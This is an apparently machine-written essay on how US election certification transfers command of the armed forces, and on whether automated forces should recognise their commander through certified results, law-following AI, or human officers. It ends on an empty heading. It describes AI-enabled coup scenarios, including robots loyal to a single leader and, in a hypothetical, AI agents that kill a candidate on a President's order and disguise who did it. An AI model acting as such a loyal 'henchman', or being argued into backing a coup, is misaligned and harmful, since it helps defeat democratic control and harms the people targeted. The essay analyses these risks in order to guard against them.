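# How election certification makes a new commander-in-chief, and whether automated forces could rely on it

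## From ballots to command of the armed forces

In the United States the President commands the armed forces, and a new President acquires that command through a legal procedure that begins with the counting of ballots in November and ends at noon on 20 January. In between, local and state officials declare the results final, governors name presidential electors, the electors vote, and Congress counts their votes. Military personnel usually have no reason to follow the details, but the details matter when two people claim the presidency at once and both give orders. A general who receives contradictory orders from them needs to know which of them is President, and American law settles that by the documents produced during this procedure and the time at which the new term begins.

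The question of who is in command also arises for automated forces, in which machines carry out orders that soldiers would once have carried out or refused. A soldier can watch the news, ask a lawyer, or stall, but a machine needs a built-in rule for recognising its commander. One possible rule is to accept whoever the formal election process names. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to build forces this way, so the design is hypothetical. How good the rule would be depends a lot on what the election process produces, when it does so, and who vouches for the result.

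### The office that commands

Article II of the Constitution makes the President commander-in-chief, a role that needs no separate appointment and ends when the President leaves office. Congress set out the rest of the chain of command in the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions. Unless the President directs otherwise, it runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of each combatant command. These commands are large organisations, such as Space Command, to which the services assign forces for their missions. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is not in this chain. The President may route messages through the Chairman, and the Secretary may ask the Chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but that oversight carries no command authority.

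Each link in the chain of command is an office, so a law requiring a combatant commander to obey the President doesn't settle which of two rival claimants is President. When Donald Trump ordered the creation of Space Command in December 2018, he invoked "my authority as the Commander in Chief". The same memorandum would have created nothing if it had been signed by someone whose term had ended the day before. The military statute therefore depends on election law to determine who holds the office.

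### From the canvass to the declaration

The totals that television networks report on election night have no legal standing. As Eckman, Garrett and Shanton (2022) explain in *Federal Election Results*, results become official only after a canvass and certification. In the canvass, election officials or appointed canvassing boards account for every ballot, including absentee, early, provisional, challenged and overseas ballots. They reconcile the number of ballots issued with the number cast, copy damaged ballots that a scanner cannot read, and add up the totals from precinct to county to state. An authority then certifies the result, officially declaring it final. In some places certification is the last step of the canvass, while in others the governor or the state's chief election official certifies the result based on the canvassers' report. State law sets the deadlines, and federal law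 has little effect on this stage. Close margins may trigger a recount, and some states audit a sample of paper records against the machine totals.

Certification establishes who won a state's vote. It does not yet make anyone President, because Americans vote for electors, who then vote for the President. Each state has as many electors as members of Congress, and the District of Columbia has three, for a total of 538. Nearly every state gives all of its electors to the statewide winner, but Maine and Nebraska divide theirs partly by congressional district.

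After the result is certified, the governor issues a certificate of ascertainment, which names the electors the state has appointed and gives the vote totals. Congress set the rules for this certificate in the *Electoral Count Reform and Presidential Transition Improvement Act of 2022*, which rewrote the Electoral Count Act of 1887. The certificate must bear the state seal and at least one security feature chosen by the state. The governor must issue it at least six days before the electors meet, under state laws that were in force before election day. (In the District of Columbia the mayor does this, and a state's law can expressly give the job to another executive officer.) One original goes to the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, and six go to the electors. Congress must treat a properly issued certificate as conclusive on who the state's electors are, unless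 a court orders a change before the electors meet.

Officials in Washington check this document only for completeness. According to the National Archives' *Roles and Responsibilities in the Electoral College Process*, staff confirm that each certificate has the elements the statute requires, contact the state if something is wrong, and publish the certificate once it is "facially sufficient". They do not re-examine whether the people listed really won, because the state has already decided that. A state can also issue more than one genuine certificate. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Session of Congress for Counting Electoral Votes for President* (2024) gives the example of Georgia, which issued one certificate on 20 November 2020 and an amended one on 7 December.

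In mid-December the electors meet in their own states and vote separately for President and Vice President. No federal law obliges them to follow their state's popular vote, though some states have their own rules. They record the votes on six copies of a certificate of votes, which they all sign. They attach to each copy a certificate of ascertainment, which shows who was entitled to cast those votes, and seal each pair. They send one pair to the President of the Senate (the Vice President of the United States), two to the state's chief election officer, two to the Archivist and one to a federal district judge, but none to the Defense Department. The extra pairs are spares in case one goes missing.

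These votes elect the President, but they have no effect until Congress counts them. The House and Senate meet in joint session on 6 January at 1 p.m. The Vice President opens the certificates state by state in alphabetical order and hands them to four tellers, two from each chamber, who read them aloud. The statute limits the Vice President to "solely ministerial duties" (clerical ones), with no power to choose between certificates or reject votes. Members may object on narrow grounds, but a vote is excluded only if both chambers agree. The Vice President then announces the totals, and that announcement is legally a sufficient declaration of "the persons, if any, elected". The words "if any" allow for a count in which nobody reaches a majority, normally 270, and the House has to choose the President. Ballotpedia's *Counting of electoral votes (January 6, 2025)* records that, at the most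 recent count, Kamala Harris announced Trump's victory with 312 electoral votes and no member objected.

The Congressional Research Service prefers to say that states certify election results and Congress verifies and counts the electoral votes, though people often describe this session as Congress "certifying" the election. The distinction matters because state officials attest to who won Georgia or Arizona, and everyone later in the process relies on their certificates. Congress has a limited power to reject those certificates, but it doesn't recount the ballots.

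### The calendar for 2028–29

Most of the dates follow from formulas in the statute, so it is possible to work them out for the next presidential election.

| Step | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Election day | Tuesday after the first Monday in November | Tuesday 7 November 2028 |
| Canvass and state certification | Deadlines in each state's law | In time for the next step |
| Certificates of ascertainment | At least six days before the electors meet | By Wednesday 13 December 2028 |
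| Electors meet and sign certificates of votes | First Tuesday after the second Wednesday in December | Tuesday 19 December 2028 |
| Officials request any missing certificates of votes | Fourth Wednesday in December | Wednesday 27 December 2028 |
| Joint session counts the votes | 6 January, 1 pm | Saturday 6 January 2029 |
| New term begins | 20 January, noon | Saturday 20 January 2029 |

The electors meet on Tuesday 19 December 2028. The old formula would have given 18 December, but the 2022 reform moved the meeting from a Monday to a Tuesday. The Hawaii Office of Elections' *Electoral College* page already lists 19 December, at two in the afternoon, for that state's electors. The count falls on 6 January 2029, a Saturday. The statute makes no exception for weekends, but Congress can set another date for the count by passing a law, and may well do so. Congress cannot move the last date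 in the table, noon on 20 January, by ordinary statute because the Constitution fixes it.

### Noon on 20 January

The Twentieth Amendment, ratified in 1933, ends the terms of the President and Vice President at noon on 20 January and adds that "the terms of their successors shall then begin". The Constitution Annotated's *Twentieth Amendment* (2022), an official commentary, notes that this shortened the terms then running by several weeks, as they would otherwise have lasted until 4 March. The amendment also set the hour of the handover, which the original Constitution did not specify, as the law scholar Akhil Reed Amar points out in a passage that Sanford Levinson quotes in *more on oaths of office* (2012). Early practice settled on midnight, which is why John Adams and his staff were still signing judges' commissions late into his last evening as President.

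Under the amendment, none of the earlier steps transfers any military authority. Suppose that by 14 December 2028 all the governors have signed their certificates and everyone can see who is going to win. The winner has no command at that point, and still has none after the electors vote on 19 December. The Vice President reads out the totals on 6 January, but the new term doesn't begin until noon on 20 January, almost fourteen days later. Until then, even if the result is beyond dispute, an order from the President-elect to a combatant commander has no more legal force than an order from anyone else.

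The outgoing President commands the armed forces until the term ends, even after losing the election and while contesting the result. In 2028–29, the term will end 74 days after election day. AFP's *Delicate dance* (2021) describes what happened on 20 January 2021. Trump flew to Florida that morning, about three hours before Joe Biden took the oath in Washington. The "nuclear football", the bag that holds the procedures and equipment for ordering a nuclear strike, went with Trump because he was still President, even though Congress had declared Biden the winner two weeks earlier.

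The outgoing President's term also ends at noon, even if the count has stalled and nobody has won. In that case, other rules determine who becomes acting President.

### Whether the oath matters

So far the transfer requires only a declared winner and the arrival of a set time. Article II may add a third requirement, an oath that the President must take "Before he enter on the Execution of his Office". If taking power depends on the oath, the armed forces must also know whether the President has spoken it, which might happen early, late, incorrectly or not at all.

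Amar thinks the oath is not a condition of becoming President. In the passage that Levinson quotes, he compares the count in Congress to a new judge's commission. The count designates the person, the Twentieth Amendment sets the moment, and "The clock and not the oath does the work." As he reads the clause, the oath is a duty that falls on someone who is already President. British monarchs sometimes reigned for months or even years before taking the coronation oath. Similarly, according to Justia's *Oath of Office*, George Washington was sworn in on 30 April 1789, yet Congress later treated his term as having begun on 4 March. The Justice Department's *Operation of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Respecting Presidential Succession* (Office of Legal Counsel, 1985) also concludes, on "the weight of history and authority", that the oath is neither a necessary step before assuming the office nor a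 separate source of power, though a new President should take it promptly. That opinion concerns a Vice President who succeeds after a death or resignation, so it covers an inauguration only by analogy.

Gant makes the opposing case in *Musings on a constitutional mystery*. Bill Clinton finished his second oath at roughly five past noon on 20 January 1997, and Gant argues that for those five minutes there may have been no President, or at least that Clinton may not have been President. A presidential term belongs to no particular person and begins on schedule whoever occupies the office, so the start of a term does not show that a given individual has entered on it. The Twentieth Amendment also provides for a President-elect who has "failed to qualify" by noon, and one could read an untaken oath as such a failure. On this analysis the oath "appears to be a precondition". Gant also allows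 for a softer version, in which the new President must swear as soon as practicable but loses nothing by a short delay.

I would not rely much on either side's strongest wording. The Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution has carried both.

In the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Oath of Office Clause* (2025), Judge Gregory Katsas and Seanhenry VanDyke write that the President must take the oath "before assuming office". The foundation's older essay on the clause, *Oath of Office*, places the oath after the President is to assume the office but before he executes it.

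Amar's reading is better supported as an account of who is President. Gant's point about terms shows that a term could begin with the office vacant, but he needs a further argument to show that the oath fills it, and Washington's case counts against that. The word "Execution" is harder for Amar to explain. Dorf (2009), in *When Did Barack Obama Officially Become Eligible to Act as President*, accepts that Obama became President at noon without any oath, but observes that one can still argue that a President may perform no official acts until he has sworn. For military purposes, this middle position has almost the same result as Gant's. Commanding the armed forces is surely part of executing the office, so between noon and the oath the President would be unable to give an order.

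Obama's first inauguration raised the question of how exactly a President must recite the oath. He began it at 12:04 pm, and Chief Justice John Roberts prompted him with the words in the wrong order, so "faithfully" ended up in the wrong place (Peabody 2009, *Imperfect Oaths, the Primed President, and an Abundance of Constitutional Caution*). The two men repeated the oath the next day, after Obama had signed two executive orders. Dorf thinks the first attempt was good enough because it kept the substance. Every recent President would have failed a test of exact wording, since they all insert their names and add "so help me God". He also notes that Obama could have cured any doubt about the executive orders by signing them again. Reissuing an order to open fire would not help much once forces had carried it out.

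The readings would differ more sharply if a President refused outright to take the oath. Levinson thinks Congress could probably impeach a President who refused, though he finds it hard to call the refusal a "high crime and misdemeanor". If Amar is right, the armed forces would have to obey that President until Congress acted, but if the oath is a condition of exercising power, they would have to disregard the President's orders from the start. The armed forces have not faced this choice so far because Presidents have taken the oath within minutes of noon.

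The military has nevertheless had to pick a moment to transfer control of at least one piece of equipment, the nuclear football. Because Trump stayed away from Biden's inauguration, there were two footballs on 20 January 2021 and two cards of launch codes, one due to expire and the other to become active. Press accounts differ on what triggered the switch. A report in the NZ Herald said Trump's codes would expire at noon and Biden's would go live "as soon as he is sworn in". 10 Tampa Bay (2021), citing American officials who had spoken to NBC, said Trump's authority would last until 11:59:59 and Biden's football would become active at noon. Fox 29's *Trump transferring the 'nuclear football' to Biden* (2021) treated noon and the oath as the same instant. The differences may only be loose wording by reporters, but a switch at noon and a switch at the oath are different rules. If the old codes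 expired at noon and the new ones became active at the oath, Obama's timing in 2009 would have left the country with no working set for at least four minutes, and an oath taken a few minutes early would leave it with two until noon.

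## The case for tying automated forces to certified results

A President who has lost an election and means to stay in power by force needs soldiers to help, and soldiers can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that automation could remove that obstacle. Even dictators need other people to fight and govern for them, which spreads power through a society. If machines can do the soldiers' work, a leader no longer has to win anyone over. The paper warns of singular loyalty, in which an AI system puts one person's orders above the law and every other authority. Tying automated forces to certified election results would be one way to make them stop obeying a President when the term ends.

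### When soldiers can no longer refuse

Established democracies rarely see coup attempts. Forethought attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting their colleagues to be loyal too. Anyone planning a coup has to persuade many people who each have reason to expect the others to refuse. Machines built to be loyal to one person would need no persuading. They would not have to make up the whole force, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the military from intervening.

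Forethought expects public scrutiny to push against such machines, but describes how a democracy might build them anyway. In one scenario, the armed forces buy AI-controlled robots as tension with a rival power rises, and are under pressure to deploy them quickly. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but don't settle which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The head of state's demand is hard to resist because he does hold that office, and a military that ignored him would be dangerous in a different way.

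The argument, which Forethought published in April 2025, assumes that AI becomes far more capable than it was then, that robots can fully replace soldiers, and that armed forces deploy them widely. It does not assume a malfunction, since a machine that does exactly what a coup leader wants is dangerous enough. Armed forces already use AI in more limited ways. Forethought's later article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mentions reports that the AI model Claude helped with targeting in the American fighting with Iran, a role in which AI advises people who can still refuse.

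Reluctant soldiers provide some protection against a coup, but it is uneven. The later article cites South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. The Congressional Research Service, however, thinks American officers' doubts about the legality of a nuclear order would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Forethought's case requires only that losing this human check altogether would make a coup easier.

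The Congressional Research Service quotes General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, as writing that members of the military must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". A certification rule would deal with only the second of these conditions. It would not have helped in South Korea when Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, because he was the undisputed President. Machines following the rule would have accepted him as their commander, and whether they carried out his orders would have depended on other safeguards. But the rule would stop machines from taking orders from a President whose term had ended.

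Forethought's remedies mostly concern the content of orders and the number of people who must agree to them. It wants military AI to obey the law, and suggests dividing control among officers, requiring several officials to approve large operations, letting courts veto unlawful orders, and fitting off-switches that do not depend on the AI's judgement. The later article adds limits on where autonomous weapons can operate. Neither publication proposes using election certificates to identify the commander, and no one else has published such a proposal, so the case for it has to be built from more general arguments.

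A certification rule could fill a gap in the published remedies. If two people claim the presidency, each may appoint a Secretary of Defense, and requiring several officials to approve an order does not help until someone knows which officials are legitimate. A machine that follows the law has the same problem, because it must obey the President and so must know which claimant is President.

### Rules and discretion

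Lawyers and economists have long debated when to bind a decision-maker with a fixed rule and when to allow discretion. With a speed limit, drivers know in advance what is allowed, and a police officer can check their speed with one measurement. An instruction to drive at a reasonable speed may suit the state of the road better, but drivers and officers can disagree about what it requires, and whoever settles the disagreement gains some power. Rules are attractive when people need to predict a decision, when many people want to check it, and when the decision-maker might be open to pressure. They work badly in circumstances their authors did not foresee.

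Forethought suggests that a military leader could use AI to write justifications good enough to persuade other AI systems to support a coup. A military AI with broad discretion to decide who is the rightful President would be an obvious target for such arguments. If it only checked for particular signed documents, the arguments would be useless, and an attacker would have to forge the documents or corrupt the people who issue them.

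Someone also has to decide what unclear instructions mean. Forethought considers several ways for an AI system to resolve them and finds a danger in each. If the system follows the private intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, that person gains power that nobody else can see in the text. If it defers completely to a committee or court, that body could stage a coup. If it relies on its own interpretation, someone may find a loophole. A formal test for who is President could still have loopholes, but it would leave far fewer questions to interpret.

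A public rule could also deter coup attempts. Forethought observes that coups often succeed because the plotters make it look as if they have already won. If everyone had known for years which credentials the machines would accept on the afternoon of 20 January, an outgoing President would find it harder to bluff officers into thinking that the machines would still obey him.

The history of American nuclear weapons gives some support to both rules and discretion. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that President Eisenhower allowed certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Later governments gradually withdrew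 these permissions. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that officials came to recognise that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

From 1957 to 1968, the standing orders code-named Furtherance also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack. Every adviser who met President Johnson about the orders in October 1968 recommended major changes, and he made them. This is an uncomfortable precedent for a certification rule, because in both cases a fact about who is in command has automatic military consequences. But Furtherance would have launched weapons that nobody could call back, whereas a certification rule would determine whose orders the forces accept.

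American nuclear policy ended up with a strict rule that only the President may order a launch, and wide discretion for the President over whether to order one. Automated forces tied to certification would likewise have a strict rule about who may give them orders, and that person would have wide discretion over whether to give them.

### Why certified results make a good test

A formal rule could use almost any fact, such as who occupies the White House or whom the Secretary of Defense recognises. Certified results have the advantage of being public and dated. The National Archives publishes the governors' certificates, and Congress counts the votes on camera on a day set by statute, so officers, journalists and foreign governments could work out for themselves whom the automated forces should obey.

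The certificates also come from 51 jurisdictions, counting the District of Columbia. An outgoing President neither appoints nor dismisses the governors who sign them, and has no formal part in the count in Congress. The Secretary of Defense, however, serves at the President's pleasure, so a rule based on the Secretary's word would give the outgoing President a good deal of influence over whom the forces recognize as commander-in-chief. A false result is still possible when the power to certify is spread among the states, and the protection is weaker in a close election, where two or three states may decide the outcome.

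Courts can correct a certificate before the machines would rely on it. *Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022* (2022), a summary from the office of Senator Collins, a sponsor of the reform, describes a fast process for presidential candidates who dispute a certificate. A panel of three judges hears the case, and the losing side can appeal directly to the Supreme Court. Because only one official in each state can submit its electors, a machine would need to check only one source per state, though that official could still issue an amended certificate.

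Finally, the rule would keep the military out of a decision it does not want to make. On 5 January 2021 reporters asked Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of Strategic Command, about possible nuclear strikes on Iran. According to The War Zone's *The Nuclear Football Is Now Following President Joe Biden Around* (2021), he answered that he would follow legal orders and refuse illegal ones, but that who has the authority to order a strike is "a political question". He was talking about how the country assigns launch authority, not about a disputed election, but an officer would have even more reason to stay out of a disputed election. A general who has to choose between two claimants takes a side either way. Engineers who designed a machine to weigh the claimants' merits would also influence that choice, perhaps years before anyone voted. If the machine relied on certificates, the choice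 would stay with voters, state officials, courts and Congress.

### How nuclear credentials change hands

The armed forces already run a system that depends on credentials. The President carries a plastic card, known as the biscuit, with a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates each day. The code identifies the caller as the President to a command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon. Knight-Boyle stresses that it doesn't launch anything. Staff at the centre convert the President's order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and launch crews compare the codes in it with codes from their own safes. Crews can confirm this way that the message is genuine, but not who won the election. Someone must have settled that before issuing the President's card.

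Public descriptions of the handover on inauguration day are short and a little inconsistent. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to Joe Biden, gives the fullest one in Ploughshares' *Nuclear Insights*. He writes that senior officers brief the President-elect on 19 January about how to order a strike. At "precisely 12:00 noon" the next day, after the oath, the launch codes, authorisations and personnel shift to the new President. Wolfsthal treats noon and the oath as a single moment, as some press reports did in 2021.

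NTI's *Risky Business* describes how the nuclear football changes hands when both Presidents attend the inauguration: the outgoing President's military aide gives it to the new President's aide once the oath is over. Amy McGrath, a former Marine Corps pilot, told Ploughshares that she did not know the exact procedure, but suggested that the same aide might stop following the old President and start following the new one. Trump's absence in 2021 required a different arrangement. Stephen Schwartz, a nuclear weapons expert quoted by The War Zone, said that at least three or four identical footballs exist, and that an aide accompanying Trump to Florida would leave him at noon and bring the bag back to Washington. The NZ Herald reported that the Stanford scholar Scott Sagan saw no technical reason why this would fail, though he thought it added some risk.

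It is less clear whether the old code stops working at noon, as some press accounts said in 2021. Coffee or Die, a magazine that covers the military, attributed the change more to the end of Trump's authority than to any expiry of the codes. If the code stops working, a machine can enforce the handover without any political information. But if the old code would still match, the safeguard is an officer who knows that the caller is no longer President. Automated forces would have no such officer, so their designers would have to supply that knowledge another way.

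A valid code is imperfect evidence that the person using it is president, because the cards that carry the codes can get lost. President Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and after President Reagan was shot in 1981, the FBI recovered his card from a hospital bin.

None of these writers explains who tells the National Security Agency whose card to prepare, or whether that person waits for a particular election document. The Pentagon would not discuss its arrangements in 2021. The DoD Office of Inspector General later examined how officials respond to a lost or stolen football, but its classified report, *Evaluation of the DoD Processes and Procedures to Alert DoD Officials* (2022), is public only in redacted form. The nuclear system therefore offers a precedent for switching credentials at a fixed time, but it is not publicly known whether the switch is tied to certification.

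### Three versions of the design

A designer of forces tied to certification would have to decide which document the machines should wait for and when it should take effect. Under the *certificates version*, the machines would follow the state certificates once these added up to a majority of electors. Under the *declaration version*, they would follow the result the Vice President declares at the joint session. The *noon version* would use the same declaration, but it would take effect only at noon on 20 January. No law assigns anyone to enter these documents into a military system, so the people in the table are plausible choices. The dates are for the next election.

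| Version | What the system would read | Who would enter it | When the old credentials would lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates version | Certificates of ascertainment, until one candidate has 270 electors | The 50 governors and the mayor of the District of Columbia, or the Archivist for all of them | When the total reaches 270, normally by 13 December 2028 |
| Declaration version | The declaration at the joint session | The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate | On the declaration, due on 6 January 2029 |
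| Noon version | The same declaration, and the time | The same two officers, with a clock that the outgoing President cannot reset | At noon on 20 January 2029, with or without a declaration |

The certificates version relies least on the federal government, because each governor's office could hold a digital key and sign its own entry without going through a federal official. Having the Archivist enter all the certificates would be simpler, but it would give up some of that independence, because the President appoints the Archivist and can remove them. The certificates also name electors, not a President, so the system would need a list of which candidate each elector had promised to support, and would have to assume that the electors would keep their promises.

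Timing is the larger problem. If every certificate arrived by the deadline and gave someone a majority, command would pass at least 38 days before the outgoing President's term ended. During those weeks, the machines would be disobeying the lawful commander-in-chief and taking orders from someone who did not yet hold the office. An advocate could rightly reply that this is when a defeated President has most reason to turn the armed forces against the electors or Congress. Designers could partly solve the problem by cancelling the old credentials early and activating the new ones at noon on 20 January, but then the forces would have no commander for more than five weeks.

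The declaration version needs only one document, issued after the electors have voted and Congress has dealt with any objections, so the system would not have to add up certificates or predict electors' votes. The House elects its Clerk and the Senate elects its Secretary to keep their legislative records. If the system required both officers' signatures, neither chamber could install a commander alone, and the outgoing President could not dismiss either officer. However, command would still transfer too early, almost fourteen days before the new President's term begins.

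The noon version fits the law best because it separates the choice of a commander from the start of the command. Amar draws a similar distinction when he argues that the count designates the President, who then takes office automatically at noon. The two officers could enter the winner's name at any time after the declaration, but the new credentials would stay inactive until noon. The old credentials would have had an expiry date since the term began four years earlier. An outgoing President could not extend them by delaying the count, refusing to concede or staying away from the ceremony, and a re-elected President would also need new ones.

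Even this version requires some legal choices. Because it doesn't check for the oath, it builds Amar's reading of the Constitution into the machines, and a designer who took the opposite view would have to add a record of the swearing-in. It also needs another document in case no winner has been declared by noon. The old credentials would still expire on time, but the machines would have no commander until someone entered the name of an acting President.

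## The case for legal judgement by machines and the case for recognition by people

The noon version would settle little more than whom a machine should obey. If the person Congress had declared elected ordered it to shell the Supreme Court just after noon, the certification rule would give it no reason to refuse. Some legal scholars want machines to follow the law as a whole, including the law on who is President. American defence policy puts more weight on people. It keeps machines under human commanders, who work out whose orders count. Both approaches were developed for problems other than a disputed presidency, so applying either to one takes some extrapolation.

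### Machines that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents doing high-stakes work, especially for governments, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. It defines an agent as a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as well as an expert would. A law-following agent refuses an illegal instruction even from its own user. The article calls the opposite an "AI henchman", which treats the law as a list of risks to its boss. A henchman still avoids many crimes, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it breaks the law whenever the expected benefit outweighs the risk. If its boss is a President who expects never to face charges, few crimes carry much risk.

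In one of their scenarios, President Palmer is losing the 2032 election campaign to Senator Stephens. She has AI military advisers that can pass her orders straight down the chain of command, a feature meant to keep the President in control if the Secretary of Defense is out of reach. She secretly uses one of them to order a team of AI hacking agents to kill Stephens. The agents take over his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

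Forces that obeyed whoever was certified as President would not have protected Stephens, because Palmer was President and her credentials were valid. A law-following agent would have refused the order, because the killing was murder and broke the law of war by targeting a civilian. The paper notes that the order would be unlawful even if the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Trump v. United States* made the President immune from prosecution for giving it.

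They would start by having agents follow the core of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, rather than every law to the letter. They care much more about murder than about jaywalking, and they are open to letting an agent take some legal risk when the law is uncertain. They are firmest about government work, where they would bar an AI agent from certain roles until someone had demonstrated that it follows the law, much as the law generally keeps people with serious criminal convictions out of the armed forces.

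The article suggests enforcing this by having government agents refuse to deal with any other AI agent without a verifiable ID showing that it had passed tests of whether it follows the law. Chips could also block uncertified agents, much as an iPhone installs only the apps that Apple allows. Either measure might have kept henchmen out of Palmer's armed forces, but only if someone other than Palmer controlled the tests.

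Earlier scholars mostly assumed that engineers would have to translate laws into computer code, one rule at a time. O'Keefe and his co-authors think language models have made this unnecessary because they can read statutes and judgments directly. The test results they cite are modest. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time and gave a correct analysis 79.7% of the time, while models recalled the right rule in only 59.2% of cases. Those figures date from 2023 and are a poor guide to what a machine could do at the next transfer of power. A model that can recite the law may also not follow it. By early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had both published guidelines telling their models to avoid illegal activity, but O'Keefe and his co-authors found it unclear how well the models complied.

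A certification rule resembles the older approach, since an engineer has to turn one small piece of law into a fixed check, and fixed checks go out of date. A machine programmed in 2021 with the procedure for choosing a President would have the electors meeting on a Monday, but the 2022 reform moved the meeting to a Tuesday. A law-following machine could read the new statute and adjust. It could also detect problems that a document check would miss, such as a court order replacing a state's certificate.

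### Who decides what the law means

The drawback of this flexibility is that somebody has to settle what the law requires when it is unclear. O’Keefe and colleagues list this among the unsolved questions in their research agenda. The simplest option is for the machine to rely on its own judgement. But it might reach "radically unorthodox" conclusions, and if machines were generally ready to act on such conclusions, they could destabilise the legal order. People also need some way to tell whether the machine has tried in good faith to read the law or has merely found an excuse.

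The authors find another option more appealing: the machine could predict how a court would decide. That ties its behaviour to a human authority that most American lawyers already accept. Federal judges do something similar when they must apply state law on a point the state's own courts have not settled. They estimate how the state's highest court would rule. A judge making this estimate could not properly consider that the swing vote on that court is easy to bribe. Similarly, the machine's forecast would have to leave out the chance of intimidating a juror, hiding evidence or talking the President into a pardon, because these might change the result of a case but have no bearing on whether the conduct was legal.

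Predicting court rulings works badly where courts are unlikely to rule, and many of the legal limits on the executive branch rarely or never come before a judge. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel fills much of this gap with opinions that bind the executive branch, using authority that comes from the President. The article leaves open whether Congress could require the government to use machines that would sometimes reject the President's interpretation, or whether this would intrude on presidential power. Some constitutional theorists also deny that courts have the final say over what the law means for the other branches, and a designer who built machines to follow court rulings would be taking a side against them.

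Giving courts the last word also creates a danger. If a single district judge could change how every government machine reads the law, that judge would have extraordinary power, and people would try hard to influence the appointment. The article proposes sending disputes over the machines' reading of the law first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress has already assigned certain election cases to three-judge panels, including disputes over a governor's certificate under the 2022 reform.

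### Two claimants before a law-following machine

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups raises the question of what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. A disputed presidency is a hard case. Suppose a President loses re-election and the joint session declares the challenger elected. The President's Justice Department then publishes an opinion that the count was unconstitutional and that the President has won a second term. At noon on 20 January, no court has ruled on the opinion, and both claimants order the same military drones to secure the centre of Washington.

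If the machine follows the executive branch's interpretation, it has to identify who leads the executive branch, which is the question in dispute. The outgoing President's lawyers would in effect be certifying their own boss. If it relies on predicting the courts, it has to predict how the Supreme Court would handle a case with no close precedent, and whether the Court would hear it at all. Thousands of drones running the same model would probably make the same prediction, so one mistake could move the whole force to the wrong side.

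A machine's own legal judgement might do quite well here. The statute treats the Vice President's announcement as a sufficient declaration of who has won, and a competent reader would give that a lot of weight. But clever legal arguments could sway the machine, and they would have no effect if it simply followed a certification rule.

A defender of law-following AI could reply that the machine doesn't need to settle who is President to prevent most of the harm. An order to fire on peaceful protesters or arrest the Senate is illegal whoever gives it. A machine could refuse such orders from both claimants using fairly ordinary legal reasoning, and this would deny a coup leader much of what a coup requires. This seems to me the best argument for the proposal in a disputed transition. The argument is weaker for orders that the true President could lawfully give. Posting forces around the Capitol,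 or withdrawing those already there, might be routine security under one claimant and part of a coup under the other.

The two designs can also work together. The machine would use the certificate to identify its commander and its knowledge of the law to limit which orders it obeyed. It would reject Palmer's order on legal grounds and, after noon, the defeated President's orders on the basis of the certificate. The machine would not have to answer the hardest legal question, but it would have to accept a bad certificate until someone replaced it.

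O'Keefe and his co-authors think the most significant objection to their proposal may be that testing agents for law-following before the government can use them would slow adoption too much. They are optimistic that careful rules could avoid this, but say the work remains to be done. The delay would be a particular problem for the armed forces, whose leaders will compare it with what rival countries are building.

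### Orders only through people

The memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI that Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026 is the clearest official statement of the view that authority should pass through people. In the memorandum, published by the White House as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he traces public trust in the military to an unbroken chain "from our democratic process through civilian and military leadership" to the people who carry out a mission. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their organisations use AI. The White House also promises clear accountability under the "Constitutional chain of command" in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

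The argument for leaving recognition to people is that they can answer for their decisions afterwards. Unlike a drone, a commander who recognises the wrong President can be dismissed by a superior or tried by a court. People can also respond to circumstances that no engineer anticipated and ask each other for advice before acting.

The administration especially wants to keep private companies out of the chain. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, block its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant temporary waivers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links the contract rule to the Pentagon's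 legal battle with Anthropic and notes that the memorandum places accountability inside the military chain of command, with no role for external regulators. Even people who disagree with the policy can accept that a software company should not decide which claimant the armed forces obey.

NSPM-11 requires AI systems to operate lawfully, so it does not rule out law-following AI. But it also requires them to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. Whoever has that power could train a machine to stop refusing illegal orders, unless someone else has to approve the change.

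The most important passage in the memorandum for a disputed presidency is the definition of "chain of command". Trump defines it as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful purpose, but he does not explain what makes a designation proper. This rarely causes trouble at lower ranks, because a colonel can check who appointed the general. But no one in the military designates the President, so an officer who asked whether a claimant was properly designated would have to look to election law. The memorandum does not identify a document or a moment that settles the question. It does call for a classified annex within 90 days, which might contain more detail.

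### What the weapons directive requires of people

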